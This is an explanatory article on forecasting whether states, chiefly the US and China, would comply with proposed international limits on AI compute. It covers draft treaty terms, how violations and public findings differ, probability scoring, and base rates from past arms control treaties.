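# Forecasting whether states would comply with international limits on AI compute

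## Limits on AI compute and the forecasts made about them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap it, require states to declare it, or put it under joint monitoring, usually with the United States and China as the first parties. No such agreement is in force. A government deciding whether to sign one would want to forecast whether the other side will keep it, which means estimating the probability that a particular state will break a particular obligation within a set number of years.

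Forecasts of this kind are conditional, since they concern what a state would do under an agreement that may never exist. They also concern conduct that the state would try to hide, so violations need to be distinguished from reported violations. A violation is a breach of the agreement by a state still bound by it, so exceeding the limits after lawfully withdrawing does not count. A reported violation is a public finding by a named authority that a violation occurred, and this finding can be wrong.

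### Why the proposals target compute

Analysts measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. They measure stocks of mixed AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets one H100e at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

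Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do than the compute used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, and compute is a proxy that inspectors can count. Training a leading system takes thousands of specialised chips, which are too expensive to acquire by accident. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the price of an H100 as $40,000. It also reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, so spreading the work over many scattered machines is not yet a substitute. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design the chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. Most of the chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity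 as whole power plants produce.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for an AI system's ability because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alone cut them by a factor of seven. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable systems every year. To address this, their draft restricts AI research and lets a technical body change the thresholds, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. Forecasters have to allow for such changes, because a state's obligations in year eight may differ from those it signed.

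### What the proposals would require

The MIRI draft is the strictest of the proposals, and its main terms are numerical.

| Activity or holding | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | No party may conduct or permit it |
| Further training of an already trained model, above 10²³ FLOP | No party may conduct or permit it |
| Other training run above 10²² FLOP | The party reports it beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
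| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Cluster of chips above 16 H100e | The party moves it to a declared site, open to inspection, within 120 days |

The ban would immediately prohibit training at a scale that developers already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold by mid-2025. They call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would need to revise, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

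The chip threshold matters for forecasting because it is low enough for small organizations to reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company or a university department could afford, and the draft makes each state responsible for every cluster in its jurisdiction. Parties may not split up a cluster to stay under the threshold, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. In a country the size of the United States or China, at least one technical breach seems close to certain over ten years, so a forecast of "any violation" would be almost no help in judging whether the state would cheat on purpose.

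Compulsory declaration is a milder obligation, and Scher and colleagues describe what it could require. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a party would give the technical body access to the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. It would also keep a register of the locations, quantities and serial numbers of its chip clusters, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. In their draft these reports support a ban, but negotiators could adopt them alone. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, an essay against grand bargains on AI, would start with narrow duties of about this kind, such as reciprocal notifications and limited inspections. Scher and colleagues also offer a staged version that opens with transparency measures. Any first agreement will probably look more like this than like a ban. Under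 a pure declaration rule, whether a run is a violation depends on whether the party reported it, not on how dangerous it is.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario published in July and usually known as Plan A, proposes a joint regime of audited data centres. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes a deal in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones (the project thinks they could trace 98.5%), and move them into licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. Training continues there under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time. The monitoring equipment would need another year or two of development.

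It is much less clear how the two governments would settle a dispute over that ceiling. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives plenty of detail on how each side could see, and if necessary destroy, the other's compute, but almost none on who decides which uses are allowed. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought a loose arrangement was better than the status quo. That may be a fair defence of the plan as policy, but compliance is still hard to forecast because, without a procedure for deciding what the deal permits, two honest observers could look at the same data centre and disagree about whether a violation had occurred.

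Friedman reports that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", a looser event, which may account for the higher range. The 48% is not a probability of violation, because a deal can collapse when a party lawfully leaves and can survive a fair amount of cheating. That forecast will probably never be tested, since the authors' own odds imply at least an 80% chance that no such deal comes about.

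### Where diplomacy stands

The American and Chinese governments are far from adopting any of these proposals. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks, which the American account calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Chinese account mentions continuing dialogue and keeping AI under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

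Even the incident channel needs work before it can operate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

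Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on television that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, Frudd (2026) quotes Trump as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though Trump did not name any.

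As of late November 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limits compute, requires either country to declare chips or training runs, or allows either to inspect the other. The United States does restrict China's access to advanced chips, and recently extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Because these are American export rules, smuggling that evades them breaks American law but does not breach any commitment China has made.

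### The reference case

With no real agreement to forecast, the arithmetic needs an invented one. In the reference case, which supplies the worked examples from here on, the United States and China agree for ten years that neither will keep more than 50,000 H100e outside monitored sites. Three values describe one of the two parties:

- There is a 20% chance that it violates the limit at some point in the ten years.
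- If it does, there is a 50% chance that a named authority publicly finds the violation within the ten years.
- If it complies throughout, there is a 5% chance that an authority wrongly finds it in violation.

These numbers are invented for illustration. They are not based on treaty records or expert surveys, and they do not estimate what the United States or China would do. The easiest way to see how they are used is to imagine 1,000 such parties.

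| | Publicly found in violation | Not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Complies | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The chance of a violation is 20%, and the chance of a reported violation is 14%. A forecaster who confuses the two questions will get at least one wrong, even with good reasoning.

The limit of 50,000 H100e is loose, at more than 3,000 times the MIRI draft's limit for an undeclared cluster. At full speed, that much hardware would perform 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. The limit is set this high so that a violation in the reference case would almost have to be something that a government did or chose to overlook. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.6 billion, so a party could hardly exceed the limit because of a careless university or a forgotten storeroom.

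### Forecasts and how people check them

A probability forecast uses a number instead of a word like "likely" or "doubtful". For example, it might give a 20% chance that a particular party goes over 50,000 H100e within ten years. Forecasters commonly begin with a base rate, which is how often the event has occurred in comparable past cases. If states had violated 3 of 30 comparable treaties, the base rate would be 10%, and the forecaster would start there and adjust the estimate up or down for the particular features of the case.

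New evidence further changes the estimated probability of a violation, by an amount that depends on the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a violation exists than if it does not. Suppose 30% of violators would refuse a particular inspection, and 10% of compliant states would also refuse, out of pride or to protect military secrets. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and triples the odds of a violation. A forecaster who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

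A single forecast is hard to check, since a 20% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 10% chance, about five should happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because anyone who knows the base rate can forecast it every time. Forecasting researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of a violation scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the violation occurs and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

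The squaring rewards honesty. If the true chance of the event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change the term *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for stating a probability *p* that differs from the true probability *q*.

### What rarity, secrecy and delay do to learning

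People get better at forecasting through repetition. Someone who forecasts rain every evening learns the next day whether they were right, and within a year has several hundred scores to study. People forecasting treaty violations get no such quick, frequent feedback.

International limits on AI compute are rare, which makes it hard to judge forecasts about whether states will comply with them. Suppose one forecaster believes that states violate 5% of agreements like the reference case, and another believes they violate 10%. If twenty such agreements ran their course without a violation, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by only about three to one, because the chance of that outcome is 36% if the first is right and 12% if the second is. Twenty compute agreements are also more than anyone now working is likely to see. The Brier score does not help much either. If the true chance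 of a violation is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% will have an average score of 0.0196, and one who says a violation can never happen will average 0.0200. It would take an enormous number of cases to distinguish them reliably.

Secrecy causes a different problem because it makes some of the recorded outcomes wrong. Of the 1,000 parties in the reference case, 100 violators are publicly recorded as compliant and 40 compliant parties are recorded as violators. A forecaster who correctly says 20% for every party will seem to overestimate violations, because the recorded rate is 14%, and will score worse on average than a colleague who says 14% (0.124 against 0.120). More cases would not fix this, because forecasters would learn, with growing confidence, to predict what authorities announce rather than whether parties comply.

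Evidence of violations would also take time to accumulate. Suppose that a violator in the reference case starts cheating on the first day and that the chance of a public finding is the same every year. For the chance of a finding to reach 50% over ten years, the yearly chance must be about 6.7%, which means authorities would have found only 19% of such violators after three years. Forecasters would have little early evidence to learn from, and the conditions that produced it would be changing. If the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms lasted the whole decade, which is not a safe assumption, 50,000 H100e in the final year could train a system that would have taken about 3 billion H100e at the signing. The temptation to exceed the treaty's limit might therefore change even if the limit stayed the same.

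## Defining a violation that a forecast can be checked against

Two forecasters could agree about everything China would do under a compute limit and still disagree about whether it would comply. One might count a late inventory as non-compliance, and the other only a secret data centre. "Will they comply?" mixes together several kinds of conduct that differ in seriousness and in law. In the reference case, where each party may keep at most 50,000 H100e outside monitored sites, they might look like this:

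| Conduct | Example | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate large breach | A government hides 80,000 H100e | Yes |
| Technical breach | Officials miscount, and the party holds 50,300 H100e | Yes, though a trivial one |
| Use of a loophole | A party rents 80,000 H100e in a country outside the agreement | Only if the text covers rented chips |
| Suspension | A party stops admitting inspectors but does not leave | Usually, unless it has legal grounds |
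| Lawful withdrawal | A party gives notice, waits until it takes effect, then builds | No |

A state can deliberately violate a treaty through acts that each look legal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence officials concluded that Russia had secretly begun developing such a missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia first tested it to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the missile to less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. By combining these tests, Russia developed a mobile land-based missile with a banned range. Russia denied that the 9M729 could fly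 that far.

Splitting one large training run among several companies would raise a similar difficulty, because each part might fall below the threshold. An article in War on the Rocks on verifying AI limits treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution. A run that uses better algorithms, by contrast, stays within the limit. A sensible forecasting question would count the split run as a violation and the run with better algorithms as compliance, but its wording has to make this explicit.

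Technical breaches are far more common than serious ones. Peter Jenkins, a former British envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that the agency's staff send a few cases to its governing board in special reports. They leave a far larger number to an annual report, if they mention them at all.

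The terms for a treaty breach have no settled definitions. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes American findings of "noncompliance", which are serious but informal, from a "violation", which requires a formal determination, and a "material breach", which defeats the treaty's purpose. But the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" and "non-compliance" to mean the same thing. A forecasting question that depends on either word needs to define it.

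Suspension is the hardest case to classify. On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons (Bugos, *Russia Suspends New START*, 2023). Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) explains that Russia had not formally withdrawn and could go on refusing inspections while keeping the option of returning. The U.S. State Department regarded Russia as still bound by the treaty and in violation of it. The department described its own withholding of data and inspections in response as lawful countermeasures, and said the United States was within its rights when it suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe the same year. Russia would presumably dispute some of these claims.

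A withdrawal is easier to date than a violation, but it does not undo earlier violations. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 that it was withdrawing from the INF Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the U.S. State Department judged that it was already violating the treaty by then.

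### What the question has to specify

The question writer first specifies whose violation counts. If the United States and China each had a 20% chance of violating the limit, and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.8² = 36%. In practice, cheating by one would give the other a reason to cheat too, so violations would tend to occur together and the chance of at least one would be between 20% and 36%. The writer must also say whether a company's hidden chips count as a violation by its government.

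The threshold for a violation should be set some margin above the legal limit. If one inspector counts 50,400 H100e and another 49,700, people will dispute how to resolve a question set exactly at the limit. A threshold of 60,000 would avoid most such disputes, but it would miss small deliberate breaches. Ideally the treaty itself would define the threshold. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement in which the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach.

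The time window needs two dates, one for the conduct and one for the finding. As early as 2008, American officials noticed Russian activity that raised concerns under the INF Treaty. They began telling members of Congress in late 2011, but the State Department did not publicly declare a violation until July 2014. The correct answer to a 2008 question about whether the department would announce a violation within five years would therefore have been no.

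A usable question that names an authority might read, "By the end of the agreement's fifteenth year, will the US State Department publicly state that China kept more than 60,000 H100e outside monitored sites at any time in the first ten years, while still bound by the agreement?" This event differs from the reported violation in the reference case, where the finding has to come within the ten years. Anyone could check the answer, but only by checking what the State Department announced.

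### How politics enters the findings

The State Department is an obvious choice of authority because it prepares the report that the president must by law send Congress every year on whether states are keeping their arms control agreements. The Director of National Intelligence concurs in the report. The department uses "violation" only when the United States has determined that a party broke a binding obligation, and "compliance concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. Some findings may appear only in secret annexes, so a question could resolve as "no" even though the government had found a violation.

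The State Department also assesses its own country, and its 2025 edition found the United States in compliance with all its obligations during 2024. That may be correct, but a question about whether the United States or China committed a violation should not rely on that country's own government for the answer.

Diplomacy can affect when an accusation appears. The Belfer Center's *Post New START*, a set of slides from February 2026, describes the United States as seeking a new nuclear agreement and opening with accusations of cheating, including a new claim that China conducted a nuclear test in 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the compliance report for assigning blame on little evidence while the Trump administration was leaving arms control agreements. The accusations may still be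 true, but a forecaster has to predict American diplomacy as well as Chinese or Russian conduct.

The IAEA's members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, as Findlay (2016) points out in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. Every case has brought political controversy, even though the procedure is automatic on paper, with inspectors reporting non-compliance and the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, passing it on to the UN Security Council.

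Iran's case shows that a question's answer can depend on which of two terms it uses, even when lawyers consider them equivalent. In 2003 the United States wanted the agency to use "non-compliance", because it expected that finding to send Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want the finding yet. The agency's lawyers advised that "breach" and "non-compliance" meant the same thing and that the director-general could choose, so he reported "breaches" and the board followed him. The board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005. A question about whether the board had found Iran in violation by the end of 2004 would therefore have resolved yes if it said "breach" and no if it said "non-compliance".

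In 2004, inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had produced small quantities of fissile material in undeclared experiments. The board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known about them, and declined to make a formal finding of non-compliance.

The IAEA board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Referring Iran to the Security Council took a separate resolution, which passed on 9 September 2026. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports 23 votes in favour and 8 abstentions, with Russia, China and Niger against. A forecasting question about the finding would have resolved 15 months before one about the referral.

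Jenkins defends the board's discretion in his article for the Arms Control Association. He argues that a precise definition would let governments ignore dangerous conduct that fell outside it, and that flexibility leaves room for diplomacy. That flexibility may well help diplomacy, but it also makes the board's findings harder to forecast. A joint US-Chinese commission that decided by consensus would be an even worse source for resolving forecasts, because the accused party could block any finding.

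### The gap between violations and findings

Let *v* be the chance that a party violates the limit, *d* the chance that the authority publicly finds a violation that has occurred, and *f* the chance that it wrongly finds one against a party that has complied. A finding can come about in two ways. Either the party violates and the authority says so, with probability *v·d*, or the party complies and the authority accuses it anyway, with probability (1 − *v*)*·f*. These cannot both happen, so the probabilities add:

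P(reported) = *v·d* + (1 − *v*)*·f*

For the reference case, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 gives the 14% in the earlier table. Here *d* depends partly on the authority's willingness to announce a violation. If intelligence agencies had an 80% chance of discovering the violation, and the authority then had a 62.5% chance of announcing it in time, *d* would be 50%.

Findings can also overstate the rate of violations. In the reference case, missed violations and false findings would cancel out if *v* were about 9%. For a party less likely than that to violate, an adverse finding is more likely than a violation. A party with a 2% chance of violating would have a 5.9% chance of an adverse finding, mostly from false findings.

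Rearranging the formula gives *v* = (P(reported) − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), so a forecaster who expects findings 14% of the time can recover the true rate of 20%. The result is accurate only if the estimates of *d* and *f* are accurate. If *d* were 30% instead of 50%, the same 14% would imply a true rate of 36%.

### Converting between one year and ten

If a party has a chance *h* of committing its first violation in any year, given that it has not done so already, it gets through one year without a violation with probability 1 − *h* and through *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

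1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

A 5% yearly chance of violation comes to 40% over ten years, not 50%. The reference case's 20% over ten years corresponds to *h* = 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2% a year, which comes to 6.5% over three years. If the party lawfully withdraws after four years, the chance that it violated before withdrawing is 8.5%.

A constant yearly rate would be a bad assumption for most compute limits. Technical breaches would probably cluster near the start, when officials are making their first inventories. Deliberate breaches might become more likely later, as better algorithms make each hidden chip more valuable, or after a change of leader. Suppose the yearly chance of a violation is 1% for five years and 3.4% for the next five. The chance over ten years is still 20%, but the chance in the first three years is 3%, less than half of what the constant rate gives.

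Repeated findings of the same violation can also mislead anyone estimating *h* from past cases. The State Department reported Russia's INF violation in each of its annual compliance reports from 2014 to 2018. Counting this one continuing violation as five would greatly exaggerate how often states start cheating.

### Questions that forecasters have already answered

Existing forecasting questions about arms control often define the wrong event precisely. *Will Russia withdraw from the New START arms control treaty* (AlyssaStevens, 2022), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covered withdrawal before 1 January 2023. The 255 forecasters gave withdrawal a 1% chance, and the question resolved as "no". Putin suspended Russia's participation seven weeks after the deadline. A later deadline would not have changed the result, because the question covered only withdrawal.

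*Before 2018, will Russia officially announce that it is suspending its participation* (2016), a question on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, covered both suspension and withdrawal. It named the party, the treaty and the deadline, and an official announcement is easy to check. A companion question used the same wording for the INF Treaty. Russia did not suspend its participation in that treaty until February 2019, so the correct answer was "no", even though the State Department had been publicly accusing Russia of violating the treaty since 2014. A perfect score on that question would therefore not have measured a forecaster's ability to predict cheating.

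Forecasts about AI treaties also depend on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Forecasters put the probability by 2040 at 37% in October 2024 and 36% in November 2025. Metaculus' nearly identical *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether both countries will have signed one, and forecasters gave that 71% in January 2025. A state can sign a treaty and never ratify it, which explains some of the gap, but probably not a doubling. Only 19 people had answered the second question, so part of the difference may be chance. Both questions would count a treaty with no compute limit, and neither covers whether states would comply with the treaty.

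The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) can be answered by counting publications, without a government having to accuse anyone of a violation. Compute agreements could support similar questions, such as how many inspections a party refuses, though the answers would be only indirect evidence of compliance.

### Why "if they sign" differs from "if we make them sign"

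The 20% in the reference case is the probability that a party would violate the limit if both governments choose to sign the agreement. Futures in which both sign are unlikely to be typical. War on the Rocks argues, for example, that a milder agreement to declare large training runs is plausible if both sides want warning of what the other is doing, but that a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to join.

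Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that US-China relations become cooperative and an 80% chance that they stay hostile.

| Relations | Chance of relations | Chance they sign | Chance a party violates, if they sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Hostile | 80% | 2% | 50% |

The chance of an agreement is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%, and about 79% of that comes from the cooperative futures. The chance of a violation given an agreement is therefore 0.79 × 12% + 0.21 × 50%, or about 20%. If outside pressure made both governments sign regardless of their relations, and signing did not improve those relations, the chance of a violation would be 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 42%. Both figures are correct, but a government deciding whether to push a reluctant rival into an agreement needs an estimate closer to the second.

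The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If fear of an imminent breakthrough drove the two governments to sign, they would sign when cheating was most tempting.

The same problem affects pairs of conditional questions on forecasting sites. Metaculus' *Conditional on New START not being renewed or replaced* (2021) shows a 3% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States by 2035. Its counterpart, *Conditional on New START being renewed or replaced*, stood at 3.6% in December 2024. The second question had 15 forecasters, so the difference is probably noise. Even a large and reliable difference would not show that renewing the treaty raised or lowered the risk, because whatever led the two governments to renew it could also have changed the risk of war.

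In Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026*, a dozen forecasters expected AI systems capable of developing AI software in July 2028 if the United States restricted compute and in April 2027 if it did not. The restrictions themselves could cause a delay longer than this 15-month gap, because a government might restrict compute in response to unusually fast AI progress. The United States did not restrict compute before 2026, and Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast.

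For a compute agreement, a question writer can reduce the problem by describing several circumstances in which the agreement might be signed and asking for a probability under each. In the invented example, a negotiator would learn much more from separate forecasts of 12% and 50% than from a single forecast of 20%.

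## How often states have broken arms control treaties

Any initial estimate of how often states would violate a compute limit has to come from other kinds of arms control, where nobody keeps an official count of violations. The closest substitute is a database of agreements since 1817 at Uppsala University in Sweden. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes datasets on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, their verification mechanisms and the links between them, but none that lists violations.

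Forecasters therefore have to count breaches using histories of individual treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear agreements detected cheating. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes breaches of the naval limits between the world wars. The table lists a breach as established if the state later admitted it, or if inspectors or historians have documented it. An allegation is listed as disputed if the accused government rejects it and the evidence comes mainly from rivals, or if the disagreement is over what the treaty allowed.

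| Agreement | Parties | Established serious breaches | Disputed allegations | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1923–36 | US, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20% over their announced size | Two American carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit | Japan gave notice and left |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), since 1970 | About 185 states without nuclear weapons, and five with them | Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Yugoslavia pursued weapons | Iran and Syria, whose governments denied pursuing them | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
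| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972–2002 | US, Soviet Union/Russia | A Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow admitted in 1989 was a violation | Soviet complaints about American radars | US withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Nearly all states | A secret Soviet weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 | American findings against Russia and North Korea | In force |
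| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | US, Soviet Union/Russia | None that both sides accept | Russia's 9M729 missile; Russian complaints about American drones | US withdrew |
| START I, 1994–2009 | US, Russia and three other former Soviet republics | None | A Russian complaint about how the US destroyed missile stages | Expired |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | Nearly all states | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, as the treaty's inspectors found | Britain's finding that Russia used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018 | In force |
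| New START, 2011–26 | US, Russia | None | Russia's suspension of its participation in 2023 | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA), from 2015 | Iran and six powers | None, since it was not a treaty | Iran exceeded the limits after the US had left | US left in 2018 |

Whether some of the naval entries count as violations depends on the definition used. The Washington treaty allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga weighed about 36,000. The US Navy relied on a clause that permitted 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also list the Japanese battleship Yamato, which was 95% heavier than Japan had announced. Japan began building Yamato in 1937, after lawfully leaving the treaty, so the ship was not a violation under the reference case's definition.

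*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iran deal as a political agreement, a form its negotiators chose so that the US Senate would not have to ratify it. Breaking the deal therefore could not count as breaching a treaty obligation. An American president might choose the same form for a compute agreement with China, because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A forecasting question about breaches of a "treaty obligation" would then resolve as "no" even if one side hid a million chips.

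### One record, many rates

Five of the eight binding treaties in the table (63%) had at least one established breach. Including the disputed cases, the INF Treaty and New START, would raise the count to seven. These rates are nearly useless for forecasting one country's behaviour, because a treaty with 185 members has many more chances to record a breach than a treaty with two. Counting by treaty also gives the Moscow Treaty of 2002, a US-Russian nuclear agreement whose limits officially applied for a single day, the same weight as any other treaty.

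Counting parties or party-years (one party bound by one treaty for one year) is more informative. For the NPT, the calculation below assumes an average of 140 members without nuclear weapons over 55 years. The rows for the great powers include Russia's 9M729 missile as a breach, although Russia denies that it was one.

| What is counted | Breaches | Out of | Rate | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
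| NPT members without nuclear weapons that pursued them | 7 | 185 parties | 3.8% | – |
| The same, by year | 7 | 7,700 party-years | 0.09% a year | 0.9% |
| US and Soviet Union/Russia under the ABM, INF, START I and New START treaties | 2 | 8 memberships | 25% | – |
| The same, by year | 2 | 182 party-years | 1.1% a year | 10% |
| Adding the Washington treaty, with Japan and Italy in breach | 4 | 249 party-years | 1.6% a year | 15% |
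| Adding the American carriers and Russia's 2023 suspension | 6 | 249 party-years | 2.4% a year | 22% |

The ten-year chance of a violation ranges from under 1% to 22%, mostly depending on which countries are counted. Most NPT members never wanted nuclear weapons or could not have built them, so their compliance is weak evidence about states that do want them. A compute limit open to every country would likewise have many members with too few advanced chips to break it. The United States and China have the chips and a rival to worry about, so the great-power rows are the better starting point for forecasting their behavior.

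Those rows are based on very few events. With four breaches in 249 party-years, the 95% confidence interval for a party's chance of a breach within ten years runs from about 4% to 34%, even assuming that breaches occur independently and at a constant rate. Reclassifying one breach moves the central estimate by three or four percentage points.

### What a clean record can prove

Baker finds no widely accepted case in which the United States or the Soviet Union, or later Russia, tried to keep far more strategic weapons than a ratified and monitored treaty allowed. Such cheating is probably the closest historical equivalent to hiding 80,000 H100e under a limit of 50,000. The lack of known cases is encouraging, but it only puts an upper bound on how often it happens.

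If each case has a chance *p* of failure and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The conventional upper bound is the value of *p* that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the 182 party-years of the four US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, the bound is about 1.6% a year, or 15% over ten years. The record therefore counts against a 30% forecast of large-scale cheating on numerical limits over that period, but it is consistent with a forecast of either 1% or 10%.

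Party-years are also far from independent. A government that complied in 1996 was very likely to comply in 1997, with the same leaders and the same missiles. If each country's whole membership of a treaty is a single case, there are only eight cases, and the upper bound is 31% over the life of a treaty. (The shortcut 3/*n* would give 38%, since it is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections. Dividing 3 by the treaty's 185 members gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that a member would produce them. However, only seven members are thought to have tried, and for seven attempts without a success the upper bound is 35%. The second figure is the better one for forecasting whether the next determined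 state would succeed. The policy also failed to stop North Korea, which doesn't count against the record because it announced its withdrawal several years before it acquired a weapon.

Inspections that work against one form of cheating may not work against another. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard inspection agreement. The same inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities, which Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built. These states presumably built in secret because they knew which facilities inspectors were watching. The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, has a better record, but states have hardly tested it.

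### Correcting for violations nobody found

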